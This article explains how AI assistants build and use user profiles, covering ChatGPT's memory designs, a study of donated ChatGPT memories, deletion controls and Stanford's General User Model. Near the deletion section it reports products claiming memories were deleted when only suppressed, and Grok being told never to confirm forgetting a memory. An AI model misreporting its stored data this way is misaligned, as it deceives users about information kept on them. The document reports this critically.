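# User profiles that predict preferences and behaviour, and how AI systems use them to decide what to say and do

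## What an AI user profile is and how it reaches the output

A user profile is a stored or computed description of one person that an AI system consults when it answers that person or acts on their behalf. In chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text), the profile is often about a page of prose. It can also be a list of numbers that no human can interpret. Developers build profiles through user modelling, which means analysing a person's behaviour to infer traits and predict preferences or future actions. EU data protection law calls much of this activity profiling and regulates it.

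Consider an invented user, Marta, a nurse in Lyon. She has told her assistant that she is vegetarian and works nights, which are stated facts. She has also asked several times for cheap recipes, and the software has added a note that money is tight. That note is an inferred trait. Marta never said it, and she may have been cooking for a large family. When she next asks what to make for dinner, the assistant lists quick, inexpensive dishes first because it predicts that she will want them. This predicted preference fails if the earlier inference was wrong. Stored profiles tend not to separate these three kinds of information. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, an essay on how companies market memory, Gaertner (2026) examines a profile in a Google product demonstration and observes that such a log contains more of what a system inferred the user meant than of what the user said.

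### From Grundy to assistants with memory

Researchers built profiles of this kind long before language models. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) described Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. New users described themselves in a few words, and each word could activate "stereotypes", clusters of characteristics that tend to occur together. A stereotype supplied guesses about the reader, such as tolerance for violence or interest in religion, each with a confidence rating between 0 and 1000. Grundy merged the guesses into one record and kept the reason for every entry, so errors could be traced. One user, John Greene, included "jewish" among thirteen words about himself. Grundy inferred an interest in religious questions and offered him a novel about a woman who nearly becomes a nun. When he declined, it asked about its reasons one at a time until it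 found the wrong one, then changed the entry. In a trial with 23 people, 102 of the 141 books that Grundy suggested with its user model sounded good to the reader (72%), compared with 54 of 114 picked at random (47%). The comparison probably overstates the benefit, because Grundy described its own picks by the features most likely to appeal and the random picks by random features. Some of the gain may therefore have come from how the books were described.

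Kass and Finin, in *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems*, argued in 1988 that any program meant to converse naturally needs knowledge about its users, and Kobsa (1993) reported that user modelling had spread from dialogue programs to tutoring, information retrieval and help systems. It became commercial on the web, where recommender systems rank videos or products by what a person is likely to watch or buy, and targeted advertising does the same with ads. Bogen, in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, sees personalised assistants as continuing both practices. She worked on AI policy at Meta and now runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation in Washington. She points to video recommendations that led viewers towards more extreme ideas, and to systems that withheld housing information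 on the basis of stereotypes. Assistants can draw on conversation, which is a richer source than clicks. In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory, which carries information about a user into later conversations, to cover more of the user's past chats. In January 2026 Google let Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, photos, search and YouTube histories, as Joshi and Bogen recount in *What AI “remembers” about you is privacy’s next frontier*. In March Google added a tool that imports a profile from a rival assistant. By September, *Which AI assistant?* (Vonk, 2026) listed five assistants with memory: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Perplexity.

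### Routes from personal data to the output

*It's (Getting) Personal*, a CDT brief by Sampson and Bogen (2025), describes the technical methods developers use to make an assistant's output depend on who is using it. These methods differ a good deal in how much of the stored material a user can read.

The simplest way for details about a user to reach the model is through the prompt, the text the user submits. If Marta mentions in her question that she is vegetarian, the model receives that detail with the question, and she can read everything she submitted. Conversation history also reaches the model as text, because the software sends earlier messages along with each new one, either word for word or as a summary. A new chat doesn't include these details unless another component has saved them. Marta can scroll back through the messages, but she usually won't see a summary the software made.

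Marta's account settings hold what she entered herself, such as her age, language and location. The software may add these to the prompt or use them to filter answers. Many assistants also accept a standing instruction that is sent with every chat. Vonk found that ChatGPT allowed 1,500 characters for this on the free plan and 5,000 on a paid one. Marta can read these entries because she wrote them.

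With long-term memory, the software extracts facts or summaries from conversations and keeps them for later ones. Users can often read at least part of what is stored, because some products list memories and let people delete them. But deleting a memory may not erase it. According to Bogen, some products in her team's tests reported that a memory was gone when they had only suppressed it, although a reader who tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT could not. The original conversation may also remain after the memory is deleted.

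Retrieval means searching a store of text for entries relevant to the request and adding them to the model's input. The store might contain Marta's documents, records of her purchases or summaries of old chats. The search commonly compares meanings instead of keywords, using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. Marta can read her own documents and receipts, but she may not know which ones the search selected for a given answer.

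Sampson and Bogen use the term user modelling only for a less visible method, in which other AI models summarise a person's behaviour, compare it with that of other users and compress the findings into what they call "a complex string of numbers". The assistant's main model does not change, but receives this string as a profile of the user alongside the prompt. Marta cannot read the profile, and even the developer may struggle to tell which of her characteristics it captures.

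Finally, developers can change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on selected examples. They mostly do this for whole professions or organisations, though according to the brief, a version tuned on one person's history is conceivable. Such a profile would have no entries to read or delete, because its effects would be spread across the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi uses this contrast between weights and stored memories to help argue for focusing oversight on memory, since people can notice what an assistant has stored about them and decide whether they mind. The argument holds only as far as the memory page is complete. A product can combine several routes, and Marta can't learn about a numerical profile kept elsewhere from a list of memories.

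### What the model receives

A text profile reaches the model by a simple method: software pastes it in ahead of the question. OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* (2026), a guide for developers, builds a travel-booking assistant in this way. Adapted to Marta, the input would look roughly like this:

```
INSTRUCTIONS
Help the user plan and book travel.

PROFILE
name: Marta
home_city: Lyon
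diet: vegetarian
seat_preference: aisle

MEMORIES
- Usually avoids checking a bag on short trips.
- Likes central, walkable neighbourhoods.

MEMORY POLICY
The latest message overrides everything above.
Treat memories as defaults and use them only when relevant.

REQUEST
Find me an overnight flight. I want a window seat this time
so that I can sleep.
```

Marta should get a window seat for this flight and keep the aisle seat as her usual choice. This depends on the model following the policy, because the profile and the instructions are in the same text and only the wording marks one as weaker than the other. OpenAI cautions that the policy block is not a security boundary. It also tells developers to save only what the user has stated or confirmed, and warns that a careless update can store speculation in long-term memory. The guide's program dates every note and passes the six newest to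 the model in date order, but it leaves out the dates, so the model can judge which of two conflicting notes is more recent only from their order.

Products supply the profile at different times. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, wrote that ChatGPT added details of earlier chats at the start of every conversation, while in other systems the model uses a tool to look up memory when the request seems to call for it.

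### The formal statement

Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE-Bench*, put the difference between the two sorts of model in mathematical form. Let Q be the set of possible queries, P the set of profiles and Y the set of responses. An ordinary model maps a query to a response:

f : Q → Y

A personalised model maps a query and a profile together to a response:

f : Q × P → Y, so that y = f(q, p)

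Two people who type the same question q can therefore get different answers, and Marta can get a different answer after a change to p alone. *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (2024) gives an older version as a probability, p(y | x, Pᵤ; θ), where y is the response, x is the input, Pᵤ is the profile of user u and θ is the model's parameters. The profile there is a set of the user's past inputs, each paired with a response the user wrote or approved. The software turns the new input into a search query, retrieves the k most relevant pairs and merges them with the input into one prompt. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the response with an action for agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Its rule π(aₜ | sₜ, hₜ, pᵤ) selects the action aₜ at step t based on the state sₜ of the outside environment, the agent's internal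 state hₜ and a representation pᵤ of the user's preferences.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish a user's profile, which exists before the question and stays the same across questions, from the preference that ought to govern a particular answer. They tested whether models could derive the preference from the profile, using 3,504 synthetic users whose chats about work and hobbies revealed their personality without naming it. In one task, the model had to comfort a user after a distressing event by choosing the strategy that suited the user's personality from a list of eight, such as distraction or seeking support from friends. Fine-tuned models chose correctly every time when the history stated the preference outright, and about 18% of the time when they had to derive it. Models that saw no history averaged 21%.

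Models trained to identify the personality trait did so from the same chats with over 96% accuracy, so the difficulty lay in predicting from the trait what the person would want. The correct answers come from a table that the researchers drew up from average tendencies in psychological studies. The scores therefore measure how well a model recovers that table, not whether a real person would have felt comforted. Jiang and colleagues warn against letting such averages override what a user directly asks for.

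### How a profile drifts from the person

Profile drift is a gap between the profile and the person it describes. It can happen because the system made a wrong inference, because the profile is outdated or used in the wrong setting, or because the system itself influenced the user.

A wrong inference adds something to the profile that was never true. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems*, gives the example of a system that assumes a user has a low income because of the region they live in. Inferring that Marta has a tight budget would be the same kind of error if she earned well and just liked lentils.

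Profile entries that were once true can become outdated. Suppose Marta mentions that she cycles to the hospital and, months later, that she has injured her leg. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for outdated memories, uses a case like this because the later message neither mentions cycling nor contradicts the earlier one. The software has to infer that the injury stops her from cycling there for now. Even after the stored memory is corrected, an assistant's answers may still rely on the old information, a problem that *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) examines. The repair step proposed in that paper modestly raised the score on the strict version of *STALE*, from 0.686 to 0.736.

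Even an accurate, current entry can be inappropriate outside the setting it belongs to. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) records a correct answer to a textbook question about GDP and GNP that included the words "Given your background as a retired police officer". This did little harm because the user only heard their own biography back. The risk is greater when information crosses between parts of life that a person keeps separate. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what is wrong in such cases. It bases privacy on the norms of the setting in which people share information, rather than on secrecy, so passing the information on later violates privacy if it breaks those norms. Whether it does depends on who passes on what kind of information, about whom, to whom and on what terms. Marta expects her doctor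 to send a blood test to a specialist but would object if the same result went to her employer.

An all-purpose assistant makes these norms harder to uphold because it uses one profile in every setting. Bogen describes a person who uses the same tool to draft work emails, interpret blood tests and plan a budget. Bogen then asks what would stop the tool from drawing on all of that when the person wants career advice. Sampson and Bogen call for controls that tie data to a purpose, so that a health condition someone mentions when asking about symptoms does not affect unrelated answers or advertising.

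The system's own influence is harder to spot. If Marta's assistant keeps offering lentil dishes, she may cook them because they are what she sees, and the software may then log each one as evidence that she likes lentils, creating a feedback loop. Rich noticed a mild form of this in Grundy, where early inferences had no formal priority but counted for more because they steered later questions and suggestions. Xu and colleagues present the same loop as the way agents improve, since actions shape later interactions and the outcomes refine the profile. Whether the loop corrects a profile's mistakes or reinforces them depends largely on whether the user ever encounters an alternative that would reveal them. Marta might also come to prefer lentils, and the profile would then be accurate partly because of the assistant's suggestions.

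### The case for profiles

Users want personalisation. Vonk hears them complain that they have to explain who they are every time, and Gaertner notes that OpenAI promoted its 2025 memory upgrade by promising that users would repeat themselves less. Marta doesn't have to retype her diet and shift pattern whenever she wants a meal plan. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the growth of personalisation mainly to user demand, but notes that personalisation also lengthens sessions and raises sales. OpenAI openly acknowledges the business benefit, telling developers that personal context creates a "strategic moat".

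A profile can also make the answer fit the user better. A tutoring program that tracks which concepts a student has mastered can match its next explanation to what the student knows. How much a general assistant gains is less clear. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, models found the right strategy 24% of the time with a short summary of the user, 21% with no history, and 18% with the complete chat history.

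One argument for inferring profiles is that some people cannot easily specify what they need. Rich chose inference partly because psychological research had found that people report their own thinking unreliably, and because a student, for instance, cannot list what he has misunderstood. Sampson and Bogen add that an assistant that adapts may give users with limited English, and disabled users who need plain language, help they could not easily get elsewhere. They also note that a system that simplifies its wording for such a user might go on to suggest less skilled jobs. The people with most to gain from inference often have trouble catching such mistakes, because someone who struggles to put a need into words will also struggle to correct a wrong profile entry about it.

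## ChatGPT's memory: from saved notes to a profile written in the background

OpenAI has built ChatGPT's memory in three ways. In April 2024 it was a list of short notes that the model wrote during conversations. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", to gather information from past chats. Since June 2026 a more capable version of dreaming has written and rewritten the whole profile, which users see as a page of prose. With each change, ChatGPT has needed fewer instructions about what to remember, and the software has decided more of what goes into the profile.

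### One trip to Singapore under three designs

*Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2026 version, illustrates the original design with a user who types "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The word "remember" was a strong cue, so the model saved a short note about the trip to a list separate from the chat. When the user later asked what to pack, ChatGPT could draw on the list and suggest clothes for hot weather. Details mentioned without such a cue might never reach the list. OpenAI compares the experience to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The notes also became stale, because the model wrote them only during conversations and no process updated them later. In August the list could still describe the July trip as a future plan.

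The first version of dreaming let ChatGPT use information that nobody had told it to save. A background process went through past chats, picked out what seemed useful and combined it into context for later conversations. If a user had compared Singapore hotels in one chat and discussed wildlife photography in another, both could now influence an itinerary. The list of saved notes remained, and users had separate settings for saved notes and past chats. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* uses the example of someone who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. OpenAI advises users to save anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, since it does not remember every detail of past chats. OpenAI now says this version of dreaming was never good enough to work without the saved list.

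Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, reported the release of the third design on 4 June. This version no longer depends on the list. The background process uses many conversations to write a single account of the user, then updates it as time passes. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a coherent prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel. OpenAI also cut the computing power needed to run dreaming for free users to about a fifth, which made it practical to offer the system to them as well as subscribers.

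OpenAI illustrates the revision with a request for takeaway food that is still available "tonight". With the outdated memory, ChatGPT treated the user as still in Singapore, where it was 5:19 on a Sunday morning, and recommended places that never close. With the revised profile, it listed restaurants near Portola Valley, California, for Saturday evening. The announcement does not explain how the software determines whether a planned trip took place. If the user had cancelled without telling ChatGPT, a rewrite based on the calendar would replace the outdated plan with a record of a trip that never happened.

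In a second demonstration, the user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore after a work trip. Without memory, ChatGPT proposes the Marina Bay skyline, Chinatown and a day of gardens or beach. With memory, it devotes a full day to a bird park, a river wildlife park and a night safari, and makes strong air conditioning the main criterion for choosing a hotel. It also steers the user away from the city's open-air food halls on the first night "because you dislike cramped solo seating". OpenAI's summary of what ChatGPT had learned from earlier chats mentions wildlife photography, air conditioning and quiet dinners. The user may have mentioned the seating separately, or ChatGPT may have inferred it from the quiet dinners, but the answer presents it as fact.

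### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI compared the Plus and Pro versions of the three designs on three abilities. The first is recalling facts from earlier chats. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks what equipment to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and a good answer has to fit the camera and lights the diver has already described. The second is following preferences, such as suggesting vegetarian dishes when a vegetarian asks for meal ideas. The third is answering requests whose right answer changes with time, like the one for takeaway food.

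| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder reported most of these figures. The 2025 score for preferences comes from Aesop Academy (2026), and the 2024 score for staying current comes from AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*. AI Tool Briefing credits the new version with the entire rise from 9.4% to 75.1%, but the 2025 system had already scored 52.2%. The first version of dreaming brought a larger gain than the second on all three tests. The 2026 system still fell short on about a quarter of the time-sensitive test.

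All three tests reward ChatGPT for using stored information when a request calls for it. As OpenAI describes them, they do not cover requests best answered without the profile, such as a textbook economics question from a retired police officer. They also show little about what else the profile contains. The recall score would not fall if ChatGPT had stored several wrong guesses about the diver, or a health problem the diver mentioned once, as long as it could also find the camera. The scores do not show whether memory makes ChatGPT more likely to agree with the user.

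### What ChatGPT had stored about 65 people

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), a team led from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, examined the contents of real profiles in the ChatGPT records of 80 people. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants used their right under EU data protection law to obtain a copy of their data, then donated it to the researchers. Each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and had used it actively for at least 90 days. About a third were in the United States and most of the others in Europe, and 58 of the 80 were men, so the group is not typical of ChatGPT's users worldwide.

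The researchers searched the records for uses of bio, the tool ChatGPT runs to write saved memories. Whenever the tool changed the stored information, it left a fixed phrase in the record, which the researchers used to find the text of the memory and the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries for 65 of the 80 people. The conversations that produced these entries contained 22,971 user messages, so ChatGPT saved something after roughly one in eleven of them.

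Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the researchers detected a request to remember or forget something. They searched for terms such as "remember", "note that", "store", "save" and "forget". This method could miss a request such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian", and it could also wrongly count a message about going to the store. The listed terms are English, while 30 of the 65 people mostly used other languages. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but the search would have to have missed hundreds of requests for users to have prompted even a quarter of the entries.

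This finding does not fit OpenAI's description of saved memories as details that users "have explicitly asked" ChatGPT to remember. OpenAI's current main help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, defines them more broadly, to include details that ChatGPT saves by itself as useful context. Those details made up nearly all of the profile for the people in the study.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify the entries using definitions from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It found that 28% contained personal data, most often names and details of a person's economic, social or cultural identity. It also found that 7% contained data from the special categories that the law protects more strictly, such as health and religion. Health was the most common special category, and 35% of participants had at least one health-related entry.

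OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. In the study, this training appeared to work only partly. About 144 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were labelled sensitive. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned sensitive information, about 60 of these entries would have been saved without a request. These labels are approximate, though. When two of the researchers classified 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o 74% of the time.

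GPT-4o also labelled 52% of the entries as containing psychological content, based on seven categories from research on theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people think and feel. One entry described a fear of failure over major career decisions, and another recorded that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. Much of the material was more ordinary. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries contained desires, a category that includes any preference or goal. A note that someone had learned what a Gantt chart is counted as knowledge. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries.

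Nevertheless, an assistant can best predict what someone will ask for next from their desires and intentions. Dash and colleagues argue that ChatGPT favours these lasting goals over passing moods because it has to keep long exchanges with one person coherent, whereas advertising platforms can manage with broad categories of interest.

### How "bands like Nirvana" became "User likes Nirvana"

Dash and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's memories mostly represent conversations faithfully, and they report that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users provided. That figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's history, which is a narrower measure than the wording suggests.

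The result depends heavily on how much history the researchers included. On average, a memory shared 47% of its words with the message that triggered it. Adding the user's earlier messages from the same conversation raised the figure to 63%, and adding memories that ChatGPT had already saved during that conversation raised it to 70%. With memories from the person's past conversations included as well, it reached 84%. Part of the overlap is therefore between ChatGPT's new memories and its older ones, and the researchers suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones.

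One participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the memory "User likes Nirvana." This was a reasonable guess, since people who ask for similar bands usually like the band they name, but the participant might have been choosing music for a friend's party or writing about the 1990s. Nothing in the saved sentence shows that ChatGPT was guessing, so it looks the same as an entry about someone who had called Nirvana their favourite band. Grundy, the librarian program of 1979, would have attached a confidence rating and a reason.

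Word overlap cannot reveal the guess either. Only one of the memory's three words, "Nirvana", appears in the message, since "like" and "likes" do not match exactly, so the overlap is one third. If ChatGPT had previously saved "User likes Thai food" and that memory were included in the comparison, all three words would match and the overlap would rise to 100%, even though the older memory adds no information about the person's taste in music.

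A separate rating in the same study gives better evidence. GPT-4o judged how well each memory followed from the user's history, on a scale from directly stated to unsupported or contradicted. It rated 77% of memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported (including the Nirvana entry) and 4% as unsupported. The 65 people had an average of about 32 memories each. At these rates, a profile of that size would contain about 24 entries that restate what the user wrote, four or five reasonable inferences, and about three entries with little or no support.

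Two features of the method bias these figures in opposite directions. GPT-4o had no access to files that users had uploaded, so it sometimes marked down a memory that a file would have supported. For example, one participant attached a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the participant's name. GPT-4o had only the typed request, so it rated that memory unsupported. But the full history again included ChatGPT's earlier memories, so GPT-4o could count one mistaken guess as evidence for the next. Two of the researchers checked 50 memories by hand and agreed with GPT-4o almost 94% of the time, which suggests it applied the scale sensibly to the text it had.

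The researchers compared memories with messages but did not ask the participants whether the memories were true, so even a perfect rating would show only that a memory matches what someone typed. Another participant asked for "cheap meal suggestions" that would give more energy during the day, and ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet. GPT-4o labelled this a logical inference, but the meals, like Marta's cheap recipes, could have been for someone else. A different user asked ChatGPT to give a named person, apparently a fictional character, a more interesting job, and ChatGPT saved the character's new career in sustainable fashion to the user's memory.

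These percentages describe memories saved by the bio tool, not the prose profile that dreaming now writes. The researchers also taught open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and had them write a memory for every message, including those that ChatGPT had passed over. The share of memories with sensitive content rose from 28% to 32–35%, and the share with psychological content from 52% to 55–59%. Dreaming doesn't wait for a cue to remember something either, so it may also collect more of this material than the bio tool did, unless OpenAI filters it out in ways that the imitation did not.

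### Viewing, correcting and deleting the profile

Users of the new system can read a memory summary in their settings and correct it, either by typing a correction or by highlighting a passage and correcting that. OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources that the page does not show individually. Marta might therefore find no mention of money there and still get budget recipes because of her earlier chats. She can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers.

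A second display, called Sources, may appear below an answer and list material used to personalise it, such as a past chat, a saved memory, a file or an email from a connected account. The user can open the material and, in some cases, mark it as not relevant. This is the most useful control for a bad inference because the user can often find the words that led to it. Someone puzzled by a recommendation for grunge concerts could trace it to the request for bands like Nirvana. OpenAI cautions that Sources may not show every factor behind an answer.

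The summary also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes ChatGPT refer to a piece of information less often but does not delete the source. If Marta chose it for a line about her finances, ChatGPT should bring up her budget less often. OpenAI does not say whether the information can still affect which dishes ChatGPT suggests.

Removing a fact entirely takes more work, because copies can exist in several places and ChatGPT can still consult any that remain. To erase the idea that money is tight, Marta would have to delete it from the summary and from any saved memory, then delete the chats in which she asked for cheap recipes, including archived ones. She would also have to delete any files and disconnect any apps, such as Gmail, that contain the same information.

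Deletion is also slow. OpenAI says that changes take time to spread through its systems and that it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. When a user turns off the use of chat history, OpenAI schedules the information it has drawn from past chats for deletion within 30 days but keeps the chats themselves. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may build a new profile from those chats and could make the same mistaken inference again.

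These overlapping copies may help explain why further questioning in Bogen's tests revealed that a supposedly deleted memory was still there. The reader who could not reproduce this had asked for the full transcript, which might have shown whether the fact came from a hidden memory or an old conversation. A chatbot's statements about its own memory are weak evidence in any case. Bogen reports that xAI instructed its assistant Grok never to confirm to users that it had changed or forgotten a memory.

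Users can avoid some of this trouble by keeping information out of the profile. Temporary chats do not create or update memories, and users can choose at the start of each one whether it draws on existing memories. If a user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat and can add to the profile. OpenAI may also use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even when memory is off.

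Dash and colleagues propose a tool that would act even earlier, rewording a message before the user sends it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a trial with about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the reworded versions as less revealing about the user. The researchers themselves judged the answers to be just as useful in roughly nine cases out of ten. However, ChatGPT would also lose details that might help it later.

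Some people preferred the control they had with the old list. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer says the saved entries had been a "lightweight configuration layer", a set of fixed instructions rather than casual personalisation. A summary that software keeps rewriting is less suitable for that purpose because its wording may change. OpenAI lets users switch back to saved memories where the option is available. In its workspaces for healthcare and other regulated organisations, it leaves the new system off by default. Members who use the system there can confine memory to a single project, so that it isn't used in other chats.

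AI Tool Briefing reports that Gemini draws on the user's other Google services instead of running a consolidation process like ChatGPT's dreaming, so users may have to check those services as well as their chats to correct a wrong inference. Google also added temporary chats to Gemini in a 2025 update that Dash and colleagues cite. Claude, according to AI Tool Briefing, relies more on entries that users manage and carries less over between conversations. Anthropic also has a process called dreaming, but Glasp reports that it writes its conclusions to files that people can read and audit, whereas ChatGPT shows users only a summary.

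## The General User Model: a profile inferred from what is on the screen

A General User Model (GUM) builds a profile of a person from whatever appears on their computer screen, in any program, whereas ChatGPT learns about people mainly from what they type to it. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents the system and Gumbo, an assistant that uses the profile to offer help before the person asks. Most of the team works at Stanford University, and Eric Horvitz is at Microsoft Research.

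The profile is a list of plain sentences about the user, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, the reasoning behind it, and a link to the screen activity that prompted it. While Omar Shaikh was writing the paper, Shaikh's GUM inferred that Shaikh was writing the section on General User Models (0.8) and was struggling with the technical evaluation (0.5). A GUM would have stored ChatGPT's note "User likes Nirvana" with a score and a link to the request for similar bands.

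### From a wedding invitation to a suit rental

The paper's main example begins when a friend's wedding invitation appears on Shaikh's screen. A program called an observer takes screenshots when the user types or uses the mouse. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, transcribes what has changed and describes what the user did across up to ten frames. The rest of the system works from this transcript.

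The next step is a privacy check based on contextual integrity. A language model looks up what the profile already contains about the user's habits and answers five questions: whether the user is disclosing anything new, what type of information it is, whom it concerns, who will receive it, and whether it should be passed on. In one example, a professor enters a password on a bank's website. The check allows the wedding invitation but blocks this transcript, because the profile records that the professor is careful with passwords and discusses money only with a spouse.

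A language model then proposes statements, writing its reasoning first, then the statement, then the score. "User is invited to friend's wedding" receives 1.0 because the invitation is on the screen, while the statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit receives 0.4 because nobody has mentioned clothes. The software gets these scores by asking the model to rate its evidence from 1 to 10 and converting the answer. The team preferred this to using the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, which tend to be overconfident. The prompt also includes a warning that the user may only have glanced at a program on the screen.

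The software now searches the profile for related statements. It finds that the user owns no suitable formal wear (0.6), guessed from recent visits to clothing sites, and that the user has to budget as a doctoral student (0.5), guessed partly from recent checks of a bank account. Using the bank account this way seems inconsistent with the professor's case, in which "financial account information" was a reason to block the transcript.

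If a new statement overlaps with an old one, the model revises the profile. In one example, a statement with a confidence of 6 out of 10 records that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing. A second statement, also at 6, records that the user sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The model merges them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raises the confidence to 10. More evidence for a claim should raise confidence in it, but the merged statement is a stronger claim than either original. Contradictory evidence can lower a statement's score. If the score falls to zero, the statement stays in the database, but ordinary searches no longer return it.

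With the wedding statements in its prompt, Gumbo's language model drafts five suggestions, among them a search for cheap suit rentals in Chicago. Gumbo has to decide whether any of them justifies interrupting, and it uses a rule that Horvitz published in 1999. Let P be the probability that the user will value the suggestion, B the benefit if so, C₁ the cost of an unwanted interruption and C₂ the cost of staying silent when help would have been welcome. Gumbo interrupts if

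P × B − (1 − P) × C₁ > −P × C₂

Suppose B is 8, C₁ is 4 and C₂ is 5. If P is 0.6, interrupting is worth 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2 and silence is worth −3, so Gumbo shows the suggestion. If P is 0.2, interrupting is worth −1.6 and silence is worth −1, so Gumbo does not show it.

Designers of earlier assistants had no general way to obtain these four numbers. Gumbo asks the language model to estimate them, with the profile in the prompt, so a mistake in the profile can both produce a bad suggestion and make the model overestimate how welcome it will be. Gumbo also applies the rule to each suggestion separately, and too many got through, so the team capped it at one suggestion a minute.

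If the user has switched on web search, Gumbo looks for rental shops and reports what it finds. It would not order a suit, because the team ruled out actions with irreversible effects.

### Ranking statements by relevance, age and variety

A profile soon contains too many statements to fit usefully into one prompt. GUM first scores each statement on the words it shares with the search, using a standard formula called BM25. It then reduces the score with age:

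adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−decay × 2 × age in days)

Decay is a number that the language model assigns to each statement, so that "User is eating ice cream" can fade sooner than "User is Ph.D. student". GUM then picks statements one at a time. To avoid choosing several that repeat each other, it subtracts a penalty for similarity to the closest statement already on the list:

score = 0.5 × adjusted relevance − 0.5 × similarity

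The table applies both formulas to a search about the wedding, with invented values for relevance, decay, age and similarity. The invitation has the highest adjusted relevance, so GUM picks it first. The last two columns show how GUM picks the second result.

| Statement | Relevance | Decay | Age in days | Adjusted relevance | Similarity to invitation | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
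| Has an invitation to a wedding in Chicago | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.74 | – | already picked |
| Will probably attend a wedding in Chicago | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.8 | −0.07 |
| Has to budget as a doctoral student | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Is looking at a page of suits | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

The budget comes second, although it started as the least relevant of the four. The statement about attending drops to last place because it mostly repeats the invitation. The page of suits mattered two days ago but has since lost almost all its weight.

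In the table, a low decay score marks a lasting fact, as the formula requires, but the scale is reversed elsewhere in the paper. Shaikh and colleagues give a decay factor of 1.0 to the lasting fact that the author is a doctoral student, and 0.6 to the passing fact that the author is debugging a memory leak. With those values in the formula, the fact about doctoral study would keep about 2% of its relevance after two days, and the fact about debugging 9%. General User Models' *Models API Reference*, which documents the released code, lists the field only as a "decay factor", so it does not show which direction is correct.

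Even with the scale the right way round, the formula heavily discounts old information. The model gives each statement a decay score from 1 to 10, so if the software divides by ten, the lowest possible value is 0.1. A statement with that value loses half its relevance in three and a half days and more than 99% in a month. If Marta's screen revealed a nut allergy in March, a search for dinner ideas in late April would probably miss it unless newer activity had refreshed the entry. GUM lets a program turn off the age adjustment for a search, which would be sensible for allergies.

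### Eighteen inboxes

To test the profiles, the team recruited 18 people with a median age of 26, most of them from an academic institution. Each exported the latest 200 emails from their main Gmail inbox and fed them in sequence to three versions of GUM. The full version could search for old statements and revise them. The second had no search, so it could revise only recent statements that fit in the model's input. The simplest version wrote statements from each email in isolation and gave no confidence scores. Participants then marked 30 statements, ten from each version, as accurate or inaccurate, and compared the versions' statements with one another.

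| Version | Judged accurate | Brier score | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.15% | 0.17 | 61.8% |
| Without retrieval | 73.28% | 0.36 | 46.3% |
| Without retrieval or revision | 74.41% | – | 42.0% |

Retrieval and revision did not make the statements noticeably more accurate, since the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. A model that read one email at a time was already right about three times in four. According to the paper, accuracy alone is easy to achieve because a system can always state the obvious, such as that someone is using a computer. Retrieval and revision did improve the system's confidence scores and produce statements that participants preferred.

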